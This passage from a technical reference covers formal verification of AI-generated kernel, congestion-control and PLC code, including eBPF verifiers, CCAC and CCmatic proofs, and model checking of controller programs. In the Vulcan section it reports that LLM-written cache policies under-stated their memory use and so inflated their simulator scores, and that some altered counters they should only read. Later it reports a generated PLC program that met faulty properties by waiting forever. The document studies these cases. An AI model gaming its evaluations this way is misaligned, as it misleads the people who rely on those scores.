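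Keel still relies on the part of the kernel's verifier that writes the formula. If the formula leaves out a way to reach the unsafe instruction, the program may be unsafe even with a valid proof. Keel also relies on the definitions of computer arithmetic and of the C subset, the assumptions about kernel functions, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. It doesn't cover the verifier's ordinary analysis, which settles most checks without a separate proof. Another tool, Agni, uses SMT solvers to check the rules that analysis uses for intervals and known bits, and kernel developers now run Agni as part of their automated testing.

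Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write Keel's C code and proofs. They also compared BCF's code with the specification to look for bugs. The researchers designed the system and chose which theorems to prove, and Lean checked the proofs. Keel is an example of kernel code written with AI help that has a formal guarantee.

### Restricting the language

Another approach is to have the model write in a language too limited to express unsafe programs. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) first examined what happens without such limits. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write eviction policies (rules for choosing what to discard when the cache is full) for a cache simulator.

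In an evolutionary search, several policies, including the one that scored best, recorded 16 bytes of extra data per object when they used up to 40. The simulator used this figure to check whether another object would fit, so the cache held more than its capacity allowed, which inflated the policies' scores. After the researchers corrected the error, the best policy performed about as well as several human designs.

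In ten runs of a coding agent, four of the resulting policies changed internal counters that they should only have read. One freed the same block of memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data, but none of the tests triggered this bug. A memory-safety check would catch the double-free but not the false size, because that size is a valid number.

Vulcan limits the model to writing a small decision function, which either computes a single number or scores each candidate, such as each object in the cache. The model writes it in Anvil, a language with numbers, arithmetic, conditions and loops of limited length.

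| Anvil leaves out | What this guarantees |
|---|---|
| Pointers and arrays | No invalid memory access |
| Memory allocation and stored state | No memory leaks |
| Recursion and unbounded loops | Termination |

These guarantees hold for every program that follows Anvil's grammar, so Anvil doesn't need an analysis that could reject safe programs for lack of precision. The guarantees depend on the Anvil compiler and on trusted functions written by people. Most useful policies need some memory of the past, which Anvil can't store, so programs call the trusted functions for values such as a recent average or percentile. If a policy needs a statistic that these functions don't provide, a developer has to add a function for it and check that it is safe.

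An interface that is too narrow can rule out good policies. In one test, the model could only choose which object to remove from eight that a standard rule had already selected, and its best policy barely improved on that rule. Vulcan's wider interface did much better on a different task, scheduling cloud jobs on cheap machines that the provider can take back at any time. Its best scheduler saved 1.7 times as much as the best one from an unrestricted search with the same budget, and about 2.6 times as much as a version without the statistics library. The researchers suggest that the restrictions helped by focusing the search on the decision.

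Vulcan's case studies cover caching, job scheduling and the placement of data in fast or slow memory, but not networks. Dwivedula and colleagues list congestion control as a task that would fit, since the sender computes a single number, its window size. The decision functions in the paper return floating-point numbers, so an eBPF version would need to use integer arithmetic instead.

Jia and colleagues' system, Rex, lets developers write kernel programs in a less restrictive language, safe Rust. The Rust compiler prevents most memory errors, and the kernel's eBPF verifier no longer has to examine the programs. Rex uses a timer to stop programs that run too long, instead of proving beforehand that they terminate. This design permits larger and more natural programs, but it adds the Rust compiler and Rex's own support code to the code that must be trusted.

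### What an accepted program can still get wrong

The kernel accepts this packet program:

```
int prog(struct xdp_md *ctx) { return XDP_DROP; }
```

A packet program can use memory safely and finish immediately but still discard every packet that arrives on the interface, which could cut the machine off from the network.

Dasu and colleagues describe nine classes of fault that the verifier lets through, and they found nine bugs in widely used or published programs. Some programs passed on memory they had never initialized, ignored failed reads, or gave the wrong length for data. Developers have since fixed eight of the nine bugs.

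One of these bugs made two of BMC's programs drop packets they should have let through. Linux can run a packet program at several points, and the program returns a number that determines what the kernel does with the packet. The number 2 means "pass" at the earliest point, XDP, but "drop" at a later point, traffic control. The two programs ran at traffic control but returned the XDP value for "pass". The verifier accepted them because 2 is a valid return value at both points.

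Heimdall, built by Dasu and colleagues, looks for such errors by comparing a program with its translation. A language model translates the program from C to Rust, and a tool derives formulas for what each version returns, stores and reports along every path. An SMT solver then searches for an input on which the two versions differ. If it finds one, the model classifies the difference as a translation error or a bug in the original. Heimdall sends translation errors back for repair and reports suspected bugs to the developer.

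In this comparison, kernel acceptance can be weak evidence that a translation is correct. The kernel accepted 71–96% of the unaided agents' translations, but only 12–22% were provably equivalent to the original, and 4–12% passed every check, including rules on the safe use of Rust. These standards are strict. Across the whole study, more than a quarter of the equivalence failures came from storing data in a different kind of memory, which may not always affect users. When the agents could use Heimdall's checks to correct their work, the best agent's translations passed every check for 50 of the 51 programs.

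On a larger set of 115 programs, Heimdall proved 109 translations equivalent. The other six, including BMC and two packet programs from the intrusion detection system Suricata, were too complex to verify in full. The proofs assume that calls to kernel functions succeed and that memory the program hasn't written contains zeros, which don't always hold in operation.

Equivalence checking also requires an existing correct program. For a new program, the operator has to say what it should do, for example "pass every packet whose source is not on the blocklist". The same kind of analysis could then check the program against this rule instead of an older version.

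A rule for individual packets isn't enough for congestion control, because the result depends on many decisions and on how the network responds to them. Dwivedula and colleagues took the PolicySmith programs that the kernel's verifier had accepted and ran them on an emulated 12-megabit-per-second link. The programs used between 23% and 98% of the link's capacity, and their average queueing delay ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds.

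## Proving that a congestion control algorithm performs well

A congestion control algorithm can be safe for the kernel and still perform badly, as some of PolicySmith's programs did, so its performance needs separate numerical targets. An operator might require it to use at least 80% of the capacity, keep queueing delay below 50 milliseconds, lose only a few packets per round trip and leave other senders a fair share. These goals conflict. For example, a sender that maintains a long queue at the slowest link keeps that link busy but makes every packet wait.

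The numbers also have to hold on paths the sender can't see. The sender observes only when acknowledgements arrive and which packets are missing, and congestion is one of many possible causes of delay and loss. Wi-Fi equipment holds packets so it can send several together, and operating systems delay them while doing other work. Arun points out in *"Solving" Congestion Control* that on Wi-Fi the measured delay can fall when traffic increases, because the batches fill up sooner. Experiments on real users' traffic include these effects, but the experimenter doesn't know what the right sending rate would have been on a path that someone else controls.

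### A path with an adversary

*Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) presents CCAC, a tool that either proves that an algorithm achieves such a number or finds a path on which it fails to. In CCAC's network model, packets enter a queue that a link empties at a fixed rate C. An adversary may then hold each packet for up to D seconds, in any pattern, as long as the packets stay in order. Finally, the packet's trip to the receiver and the acknowledgement's return take a fixed time.

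The adversary represents Wi-Fi batching, busy operating systems and everything else that delays packets for reasons other than congestion. The model is nondeterministic: it specifies what can happen but not how likely it is. A probabilistic model would require the frequency of each kind of delay, which differs from path to path and is mostly unknown. A proof in CCAC covers every pattern of delay within the bound, but one very unlikely pattern can be enough to refute a property.

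The full model also lets a path save up unused capacity for up to D seconds and then deliver a burst faster than C, as many traffic limiters do. If buffers are unlimited, two such paths in a row behave like one path with the lower of the two rates and the sum of the two delays, so one model can represent a long chain of devices. Arun and colleagues suggest setting D to one round-trip time, because no sender can react to changes faster than that.

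The model has to exclude some paths. If C could change arbitrarily at any moment, the model would include links that deliver almost nothing whatever the sender does, and no useful property would be provable. It also excludes paths on which a device with a tiny buffer follows one that sends large bursts, since any algorithm would lose packets there.

### From the path to a formula

CCAC describes the path and the algorithm at a small number of time steps and passes the description to an SMT solver. The lines below simplify that description and assume an unlimited buffer. Time is measured in round trips without queueing, and one unit of data is what the link can carry in one such round trip. `A` is the total data sent so far, `S` the total data delivered, and `W` the total unused capacity.

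```
Unused capacity:  W[t] > W[t-1]  only if  A[t] <= t - W[t]
Fastest delivery: S[t] <= t - W[t]  and  S[t] <= A[t]
Slowest delivery: S[t] >= (t - D) - W[t-D]
Sender:           A[t] = max(A[t-1], S[t-1] + window[t])
Violation:        S[T] - S[0] < 0.5 * T
```

The first line lets capacity go unused only when the sender has sent too little to fill the link. The fourth line keeps one window of data in transit, based on acknowledgements that left the receiver one round trip earlier. The user adds formulas for how the algorithm changes its window. C equals 1 in these units, so a result applies to links of any speed and the formulas never multiply two unknowns, which would slow the solver down.

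The last line constrains the sender to use less than half of the capacity over T steps. The solver can choose the delays and the starting state. If it finds no solution, utilisation over those T steps is at least 50% on every path in the model.

The formulas are a coarse approximation because they use only one to three steps per round trip. Arun and colleagues wrote them to allow everything the continuous model allows and somewhat more. A proved bound therefore also holds in the continuous model, but a counterexample may be impossible there, so a person has to check it. The solver could also return a trivial counterexample that starts with a tiny window. To find lasting problems, the user can require the final state to match the initial one, so that the pattern can repeat forever.

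A proof for ten round trips doesn't cover the eleventh. Extending it takes induction, as in the analysis of Copa, a delay-based algorithm that two of CCAC's developers had designed earlier:

1. A person guesses a range of window sizes and queue lengths in which Copa settles.
2. The solver proves that from any state outside this range, Copa moves towards it.
3. It proves that Copa never leaves the range once inside.
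4. It proves that inside the range, Copa uses at least 50% of the capacity over T steps.

The end of each period is a permitted start for the next, so the 50% holds as long as the link rate stays the same. If the rate changes, the argument starts again from step 2. This proof assumes an unlimited buffer, delays of at most one round trip, and only one device on the path causing those delays.

### What a sender can infer

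The adversary prevents the sender from measuring the link's capacity exactly. Suppose the sender receives acknowledgements for 12 Mbit of data in one second, D is 0.2 seconds, and the link was busy throughout. Some of this data may have left the queue up to 0.2 seconds before the second began, so the 12 Mbit could be the output of up to 1.2 seconds. Or the adversary may still be holding back the last 0.2 seconds of output, so the 12 Mbit could be the output of only 0.8 seconds.

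```
12 <= 1.2 * C    so    C >= 10 Mbit/s
12 >= 0.8 * C    so    C <= 15 Mbit/s
```

A sender can receive identical acknowledgements on a 10 Mbit/s link and a 15 Mbit/s link, so it can't tell which one it is using. Sending at 15 Mbit/s on the slower link adds 5 Mbit to the queue every second, while sending at 10 Mbit/s on the faster link leaves a third of the capacity unused. Measuring 120 Mbit over ten seconds would narrow the range to 11.8 to 12.2 Mbit/s, but the capacity may change in the meantime.

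*Towards provably performant congestion control* (Agarwal, Arun and colleagues, 2024) derives these bounds and uses CCAC to confirm that no path in the model violates them. The upper bound applies only if the link was busy, because a slow stream of acknowledgements may just mean that the sender sent little. Packet loss from a full buffer is evidence that the link was busy, as is a round-trip time that stays longer than the adversary alone could make it.

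### Weaknesses in widely used algorithms

CCAC found an unexpected weakness in AIMD, the classic rule that increases the window slowly and halves it after a loss. In its example, the buffer holds two units of data and an adversary can add one round trip of delay.

1. The extra delay lets the window grow to four units before the buffer overflows. One packet is lost, and the sender halves its window to two.
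2. Once only two units are still on their way, the path delivers nothing for one round trip. It then drops one unit and delivers the other all at once.
3. Both units now count as gone from the network, so the sender sends two new units in one burst. It doesn't halve its window again, because it treats these losses as part of the first one.
4. The burst overflows the buffer. This loss counts as a new one, and the window falls to one unit.

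With one unit per window and a round trip twice as long as normal, the sender uses 50% of the capacity, and the pattern can repeat. A standard safeguard limits how many packets a sender may send in response to one acknowledgement, but it doesn't help here because the acknowledgements arrive in a burst.

BBR, an algorithm from Google, estimates a path's capacity from the rate at which acknowledgements arrive. Once every eight round trips, it sends slightly faster to check whether the path can carry more. CCAC found a path that doesn't deliver the extra packets any faster, so BBR keeps its low estimate and can use an arbitrarily small share of the link. On most real paths, irregular delays hide the problem by leading BBR to overestimate the capacity, so it would be more likely to appear on a path with very steady delivery.

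Sending at twice the calculated rate avoids this. With that change and an unlimited buffer, CCAC found no lasting pattern of underutilisation, although Arun and colleagues note that this isn't a formal proof for all time. They expect the change to increase the average delay. Facebook had made the same change independently, so the tool explained an existing fix in production code. Arun writes that Meta now uses it for most of its user-facing traffic.

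Copa's 50% guarantee no longer holds when several devices on the path delay packets. Copa's design assumes that when it sends too slowly, the queue empties at some point in every round trip, so at least one packet arrives without delay. But each device's queue empties at a different time, so every packet waits in at least one of them. Copa treats this delay as congestion and can slow down until it uses almost none of the capacity. Its designers hadn't considered this case until CCAC produced it.

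### When one sender starves another

These results concern a single sender. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) proves a theorem about two senders that use the same algorithm and share a link. The theorem applies to algorithms that keep the delay bounded and settle into a narrow range of queueing delays. If delays unrelated to congestion can vary by more than twice the width of that range, some pattern of these delays gives one sender an arbitrarily small share of the link compared with the other.

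This happens because such an algorithm has to represent a wide range of sending rates with a small range of delays. Suppose two senders each aim for a rate of four packets divided by the queueing delay they measure. A delay of 0.4 milliseconds then means 10,000 packets per second, and a delay of 4 milliseconds means 1,000. If the real queueing delay is 0.4 milliseconds but one sender's packets always arrive 3.6 milliseconds later for some other reason, that sender measures 4 milliseconds and sends at a tenth of the other's rate. The imbalance persists because each sender is already at the rate that matches the delay it measures.

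An algorithm can therefore have at most two of three properties: high throughput, a small and stable delay, and freedom from starvation. Arun (2022) adds in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* that every delay-bounding algorithm the researchers knew of settles in this way, but that one that doesn't might avoid this limit. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan have since presented, in *FRCC*, what they describe as the first algorithm with a proved limit on unfairness. *Contracts* (2025) examines the rules senders use to turn signals such as delay into fair rates, and finds that the choice of rule forces trade-offs between robustness, fairness, congestion and generality.

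### Generating an algorithm together with its proof

CCAC can show that an algorithm fails, but not how to repair it or whether any algorithm would succeed. Agarwal and colleagues built CCmatic to search for algorithms that meet a requirement. It uses a counterexample-guided loop in which an SMT solver, not a language model, proposes each candidate by filling in the numbers in a short program of if-statements. CCAC then looks for a path on which that program fails. If it finds one, the solver discards every program that would make the same choices on that path and proposes another. The loop ends when CCAC finds no such path or no programs are left.

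Existing algorithms track many statistics, such as averages and trends of the delay. To keep the search small, CCmatic's programs use only the belief set, which is the set of all paths, with their current queues, that could have produced everything the sender has observed. In the earlier example, the belief set contains links from 10 to 15 Mbit/s.

A theorem shows that if any deterministic algorithm meets the requirement, then so does one whose sending rate depends only on the belief set. Similarly, the best move in chess depends on the position, not on how the players reached it. The belief set determines what the network can do next, and together with the next observation it determines the new belief set. Suppose a working algorithm picks different rates after two histories that lead to the same belief set. Either rate must then be acceptable after both histories, so a version that picks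 the first rate in both cases also works.

CCmatic replaces the full belief set with simple upper and lower bounds, because the exact set can be very complicated. This keeps the proofs valid, but the search may miss an algorithm that exists. One of the programs it found is short enough to state in two lines, where `CL` is the lower bound on the capacity:

```
if a queue must exist:  rate = CL / 2
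otherwise:              rate = 2 * CL
```

With a lower bound of 10 Mbit/s, this program sends at 5 Mbit/s if the measured delay is longer than the adversary could have caused alone, and at 20 Mbit/s otherwise. A delay that long means there is a queue, and a queue can build up only at a busy link, so the sender slows down only when the link is in use. Because it always slows down when the delay is that long, the queue can't grow without limit.

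The table gives the worst-case bounds that Agarwal and colleagues proved for this program and for a more cautious one. The delays are for a path with a normal round trip of 50 milliseconds and up to 50 milliseconds of other delay.

| Program | Network model | Utilisation | Round-trip time | Packets lost per 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc_qdel (above) | Full CCAC model, large buffers | At least 89% | At most 440 ms | At most 3 |
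| cc_probe_slow | Fixed-rate queue with added delay, any buffer | At least 30% | At most 150 ms | At most 2 |

These bounds hold once the algorithm has settled. They are loose, and both programs did better in emulation. On emulated paths with irregular delays and small buffers, cc_probe_slow's losses stayed constant as capacity grew, while those of the first version of BBR increased.

Emulation also exposed a gap in the specification. Another program, cc_probe_drain, regularly lost many packets, although the researchers had asked for one that didn't. Their formula permitted large losses while the sender was still narrowing its belief set, and the program did this repeatedly. When they closed the gap, CCmatic found no solution.

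### What no algorithm can do

CCmatic tries only some of the possible programs, so an empty search doesn't prove that the task is impossible. But one empty search led Agarwal and colleagues to prove a tradeoff. On a path with irregular delays and a buffer that holds at most D seconds of traffic, an algorithm that avoids very low utilisation must either risk losses that grow with the capacity or take a time proportional to the capacity to reach full speed.

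On such a path, the queue never adds more than D seconds of delay, and the adversary can add just as much. Delay measurements are therefore useless, and the sender has to raise its rate until packets are lost. If it is willing to lose *f* packets at a time and the buffer holds *b* seconds of traffic, the highest rate it can reach after *k* round trips is roughly

*F*(*k*) = *F*(*k* − 1) + *f* / *b*

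A sender that accepts the loss of 10 packets, with a buffer of 10 milliseconds, can raise its rate by 1,000 packets per second in each round trip. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 packets per second takes 99 round trips, or about five seconds if each takes 50 milliseconds. A sender that accepts the loss of a full buffer can double its rate in each round trip and needs only seven, but it risks losing 640 packets in the last one.

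Irregular delays cause this trade-off. On a link without them, a sender can transmit a few packets back to back and calculate the capacity from the gaps between them when they arrive. When delays are irregular, no human or AI can write an algorithm that gives an operator both fast growth and almost no loss on small buffers.

### Algorithms written by language models

Most work with language models has instead scored algorithms in emulation or simulation. In *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models*, He, Gottipati and colleagues (2025) had four models each propose 3,000 changes to the version of BBR in MsQuic, Microsoft's implementation of the QUIC protocol. About 3,600 of the 12,000 compiled. The researchers ran these under 408 emulated conditions based on recordings from broadband, Starlink, 4G and 5G networks.

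The best version, from Qwen-2.5-72B, raised throughput by 27% with almost no change in latency. Adjusting five of BBR's existing settings raised throughput by 9.7%, so most of the gain came from the new code, which reduces the window in response to lost packets and longer delays. But 27% is an average over the same conditions that the researchers used to pick this version from thousands of candidates, so gains on new paths could be smaller. Every test used a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, and the score didn't include fairness. The algorithm could also barely work on some paths despite a good average, and CCAC searches for such paths. He and colleagues measured these gains but didn't prove a lower bound.

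*Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control* (Zhang, Bagheri and Xu, 2025) presents NECC, a system that lets a user describe a need in ordinary language, such as streaming 2K video over a 60 Mbit/s home connection. NECC uses GPT-4o to modify an existing Linux algorithm and loads the result through eBPF. Each program has to compile, pass the eBPF check and then pass three groups of emulated tests. These check that the stream gets enough capacity, leaves a share for others and slows down when losses persist.

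For one algorithm, the best program passed all the tests after two rounds of feedback. In a separate test, a modified version of another algorithm gave much better video quality than the original on a congested connection. Nothing was proved about performance. Many of the first drafts also implemented their ideas incorrectly in kernel code. Of 30 modified versions of Cubic, 27 calculated throughput with a wrong formula, and six misread the round-trip time, which Linux stores in eighths of a microsecond.

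Two systems give the model other roles. *Utility Function is All You Need* (2026) has a model write the function that a sender tries to maximise, and reports improvements of 37% to 142% over earlier methods but gives no worst-case bound. In *CCA Reimagined*, Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026) let GPT-4o-mini set the window directly during a simulated connection. This cut latency by up to 50% with little loss of throughput, but the model's connections did worse than those using conventional algorithms when they shared a link. CCAC couldn't check such a sender, because there is no fixed rule to turn into formulas. The researchers also had GPT-5 rewrite the model's behaviour as an ordinary algorithm. That algorithm could in principle be verified, but the proof wouldn't apply to the model.

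### Using counterexamples to guide a language model

In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) gave a model the cases in which an algorithm does worst, along with suggestions for fixing them. They tested their system, Robusta, on traffic engineering, which means spreading traffic over a network's paths. They started with a rule used by Microsoft that sends small flows along their shortest paths and optimises the rest. They then used an analysis tool to search for traffic on which this rule falls furthest short of the best possible result.

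On 1,500 difficult cases that the model hadn't seen, the largest shortfall of Robusta's algorithms was 0.5% of the original rule's. For FunSearch, an evolutionary search that scores candidates on random cases, it was 14%. This is strong evidence that difficult cases are better feedback than random ones. It doesn't prove that the new algorithms perform well, because Karimi and colleagues ran the analysis tool only on the original rule. The tool needs a mathematical model of each algorithm it analyses, and they found that language models couldn't supply one for the new algorithms without further help. The new algorithms may therefore have weaknesses that the original rule didn't have.

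Translating code into formulas is also the obstacle to proving that congestion control code from a language model performs well. CCmatic's verifier doesn't depend on where a candidate comes from, so a language model could replace the solver without weakening the guarantee, provided it wrote short rules in CCmatic's format. A change to MsQuic's BBR is much harder to check, because the algorithm has 31 functions and over 1,000 lines of code. Someone would have to translate that code into formulas and show that the two match. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in Karimi and colleagues' experiment and may be able to write the formulas, but a mistake in the formulas could still lead to a valid proof about the wrong algorithm.

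### Where the guarantees stop

CCAC's model leaves out some things that real networks do, such as delivering packets out of order. It can include losses unrelated to congestion, but Arun and colleagues switched these off in their case studies. Such assumptions are common. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) notes that earlier formal work on congestion control often assumes that the network never duplicates messages, or never reorders or loses acknowledgements.

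CCAC and CCmatic also analyse only one sender at a time. With several senders, the formulas contain products of unknowns, which the solver couldn't handle. CCmatic's guarantees therefore don't cover fairness. When Agarwal and colleagues tested its algorithms together in emulation, only some shared the link fairly.

Solver time limits what these tools can do. CCAC could answer every query using linear formulas that covered fewer than 20 time steps, often within minutes. CCmatic has to run many such queries, so its searches take longer. Its search for cc_qdel among about 30,000 candidates took up to two hours, and its largest search, among 300 billion, took 13 hours. The programs it can find have at most a few branches.

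Finally, the proofs concern simplified algorithms, not the code that runs. CCAC's version of BBR includes only the core idea, and its versions of both BBR and Copa assume that the sender knows the exact round-trip time without queueing. Agarwal and colleagues first implemented their algorithms in the Linux kernel, but moved them to an ordinary program outside it after finding bugs in the code that spaces out packets and an interface that was too limited for their purpose. A proof about the sending rate is of little use if the kernel sends packets at a different rate, so the code that spaces out packets is also part of the trusted base.

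## Checking industrial controllers and feedback loops that run over a network

Proofs about congestion control cover simplified algorithms because translating the full code into formulas takes a lot of work. Programs for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are easier to translate because they rarely allocate memory and repeat the same steps in every cycle. A tool can therefore turn the program itself into a model and check the model. The result covers the code but not the machine it controls or the network between them, so a feedback loop that runs over a network needs a separate proof for those parts.

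### The scan cycle as a state machine

In each scan cycle, a PLC copies the sensor values into memory, runs the program once and writes the results to the outputs. The copied inputs stay fixed while the program runs, and variables keep their values until the next cycle.

Suppose a language model has written this program for an industrial mixer, whose motor must not run while the lid is open:

```
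IF Start AND NOT LidOpen THEN Motor := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Stop THEN Motor := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The program remembers only `Motor` from one cycle to the next, so it has two states. In each state, the three inputs can take eight combinations, which gives 16 transitions. The requirement in temporal logic, where `G` means "always", is:

```
G ( end_of_cycle -> ( Motor -> NOT LidOpen ) )
```

It applies at the end of the cycle because the PLC writes its outputs only then. A model checker starts with the motor off, follows the transitions and finds a violation in the second cycle:

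| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | TRUE | FALSE |
| Stop | FALSE | FALSE |
| LidOpen | FALSE | TRUE |
| Motor at the end | TRUE | TRUE |

The program checks the lid only when it starts the motor. A tester who presses Start with the lid open would miss this fault, because the motor correctly stays off. Changing the second condition to `Stop OR LidOpen` fixes the fault. None of the 16 transitions then ends with the motor on and the lid open, which proves the requirement for any number of cycles. A program that never starts the motor would also meet this requirement, so the engineer should add a second one requiring the motor to be on at the end of any cycle in which Start is on and the other two inputs are off.

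PLCverif, a tool from the particle physics laboratory CERN, automates these steps for Siemens controllers. The user states a requirement by filling in the blanks of a fixed English sentence, which PLCverif turns into temporal logic. PLCverif also translates the program into a graph of which statement can follow which, simplifies the graph and passes it to an existing model checker, such as nuXmv or CBMC. The model checker nuXmv can prove that a requirement holds for all cycles, while CBMC checks conditions written into the code for only a limited number of cycles.

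Long counterexamples can be hard to use. *PLCverif* (2022) notes that when many variables interact, it is hard to work out which part of the code caused the failure.

### Operator commands for a fusion reactor

In *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications* (2017), Fernández, Darvas and colleagues used PLCverif on a program for the experimental fusion reactor ITER. ITER's PLCs run interlocks, which stop equipment from operating in dangerous conditions. During maintenance, an operator sometimes has to override an interlock from the control room, but a corrupted or misdirected message must not trigger an override.

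The protocol assumes nothing about the network's reliability. The operator's station sends three messages, each with the PLC's identifier, a step number and a code, and the PLC answers each one. The PLC overrides the signal only if all three messages arrive in order, with the right codes, within a time limit. It ignores messages for other PLCs and aborts if a step number or code is wrong.

One requirement was that the PLC acknowledge a correct first message. The program has about 1,500 lines and 150 variables, about 50 of which are not Boolean. If each of those 50 took 16 bits, they would have 2⁸⁰⁰ possible combinations of values. PLCverif simplified the model, and the team also simplified it by hand, for example by using smaller integers. nuXmv then found a counterexample in 29 seconds.

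At first the requirement was wrong because it didn't account for messages for other PLCs, communication faults and periods when overrides are disabled. After the team excluded these cases, a two-cycle counterexample remained, in which the PLC doesn't acknowledge a correct first message that arrives in the same cycle the override function becomes enabled. The experts were still looking for the cause when the paper appeared.

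CBMC found more worrying runs within seconds. In some, the PLC overrode a signal even though messages had arrived out of order or overlapped with erroneous ones. In others, it carried out an operation the operator had aborted. Fernández and colleagues caution that these could be real faults, gaps in the requirements or errors in the translation. The model also left out the checks the operator's station makes, although the PLC is supposed to be safe without them.

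The team also used CBMC to check a claim they knew to be false, that no override can succeed. The counterexample was a successful override, which showed that the model could reach the protocol's normal behaviour. A model that could never complete an override would have satisfied many of the safety requirements vacuously.

### Language models with a model checker

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) describes an early counterexample-guided loop for PLC code. The language model drafts a design, writes the program, and revises it in response to errors from a compiler and then from the model checker nuXmv. It also translates the description of the plant into the formal properties, so one misreading can affect both the program and the properties it is checked against.

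*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divided the work among several agents and used the verifier PLCverif in the generation loop. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested both systems and two others on 117 tasks from the Agents4PLC benchmark, with seven newer language models.

| System and test | Compiled | Passed model checking | Who wrote the properties |
|---|---|---|---|
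| LLM4PLC, 2024, best model, 40 files | 72.5% | Not part of this test | The language model |
| LLM4PLC, 2026 test, 117 tasks | | 30.2% | The developers of Agents4PLC, with corrections after an audit by PLC engineers |
| AutoPLC, same test | | 62.4% | Same |
| Agents4PLC, same test | | 63.9% | Same |
| SemaPLC, same test | 99.2% | 72.6% | Same |

The 2026 figures are averages over the seven models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of them, SemaPLC reached 82.1%, and the same agent without SemaPLC's tools and instructions reached 71.8%.

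Feedback from a model checker seems to have contributed little to these scores. AutoPLC, a 2025 system that relies on compiler messages, did almost as well as Agents4PLC. SemaPLC, which compiles each program and runs it on test inputs, did best, and it used PLCverif only for the final evaluation. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Agents4PLC took 454 seconds per task, compared with 71 for SemaPLC. Tu and colleagues attribute this difference largely to the model checker.

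A program passed if it satisfied at least 80% of its properties. The average task has about five, so a typical program could violate one, even the interlock, and still pass. However, a property counted as violated whenever PLCverif couldn't determine whether it held, so some of the programs that failed may be correct. In a separate analysis of programs from SemaPLC, PLCverif couldn't determine whether any of the 174 properties of programs with timers held.

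PLC engineers found errors in the properties for 43 of the 117 tasks, including wrong constants, contradictions and tautologies. A tautology holds for every program, so it raises the score without checking anything.

Other studies test programs by running them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared generated programs with hidden reference programs after every scan cycle. Across eight language models and four ways of using them, 84.0% of the programs compiled and 72.1% matched the reference throughout.

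One of the failed programs was a shift register, which should move four stored bits along by one place. GPT-4o's program overwrote the first bit before copying it to the second, so the new bit spread to all four places in a single cycle. A reset two cycles later hid the error. Of 157 programs with wrong behaviour, 98 had the right outputs in the last cycle of each test. A model checker would also catch such temporary errors if someone had written a property about the shift.

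Scores for generated controller code depend heavily on how it is judged. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* reports near-perfect results on 25 use cases, but its scores are based on the programs' similarity to a reference text and on the opinions of language models and experts. It leaves real-time behaviour and communication delays to future work.

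### Programs that pass and machines that stop

An output such as `Motor := FALSE` only commands a mixer's motor to stop, and the blades may keep turning for a while. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated plants whose equipment takes time to respond. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece, even though the program gave its commands in the right order.

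GPT-5.5 completed the job in 84% of cases on easy tasks but in only 24.5% on hard tasks, where independent jobs share equipment. Adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC, all using GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve the results.

One program from the Agents4PLC version satisfied the properties the system had generated for it but could never finish its task. It had to hand a workpiece to a receiver and waited for confirmation of receipt before letting go, but the receiver could confirm only after the program let go. The generated properties contained the same mistake, and the program satisfied them by waiting forever.

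Checking the liveness property that the receiver eventually gets the workpiece would expose this fault. But a sensor reports receipt, and if the model checker can choose inputs freely, as in the mixer example, it can leave that sensor off forever, and every program would fail the check. Someone has to add a model of the plant in which the sensor switches on soon after the release. If the language model writes the plant model too, it may repeat the same error, so an engineer who knows the equipment should check the plant model.

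### Correct code in an unstable loop

Even an exact model of the machine isn't enough if measurements can go missing on the way to the controller. Let *x* be a machine's distance from its target position. Without control, the distance grows by 20% in every cycle. The controller adds a correction *u*:

*x*(*k* + 1) = 1.2*x*(*k*) + *u*(*k*)

```
if packet_arrived: u = -x
else:              u = 0
```

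The new distance is 1.2*x* − *x* = 0.2*x* when the measurement arrives and 1.2*x* when the network loses the packet. A verifier can easily prove that the code computes the specified *u* in both cases.

Whether the machine settles depends on the probability *p* of losing a packet. The square of the distance shrinks to 0.04 of its value with probability 1 − *p* and grows to 1.44 times its value with probability *p*. If losses are independent, the average square changes in each cycle by the factor

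0.04(1 − *p*) + 1.44*p* = 0.04 + 1.4*p*

The average decays only if this factor is below 1, so *p* must be below 0.96 / 1.4, or about 0.69. At 50% loss the factor is 0.74, so the average decays. At 80% loss it is 1.16, and the average grows without limit even though the code is just as correct.

Between 69% and about 90% packet loss, almost every run eventually settles, but the average distance grows because a few runs lose so many packets in a row that their distance becomes enormous. An operator would want to avoid this range because the machine might break in one of those runs.

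Small changes to the controller or the network move the limit a long way:

| Network | Missing measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | Command 0 | Average square decays below 69% loss |
| Independent losses | Reuse the last measurement | Average square decays below 31% loss |
| 10% loss, in bursts of 3.3 packets on average | Command 0 | Average square grows |
| No losses, but every measurement is one cycle late | Does not occur | The machine swings back and forth forever |

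The second row describes the controller shown at the start of this reference, which keeps using the last measurement. If a measurement of 1 arrives but the next two packets are lost, the controller repeats the correction −1. The distance goes from 1 to 0.2, then to −0.76 and −1.91, so the machine overshoots further each time. Reusing old measurements can work better on machines that change slowly, but here it more than halves the loss the loop can tolerate.

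In the third row, each loss is followed by another with probability 0.7. During a burst, the average square is multiplied by 0.7 × 1.44, or 1.008, just enough for it to grow. Independent losses at the same average rate of 10% would be harmless, so an engineer can't distinguish the two networks by measuring only the average loss rate.

### Proving that the loop settles

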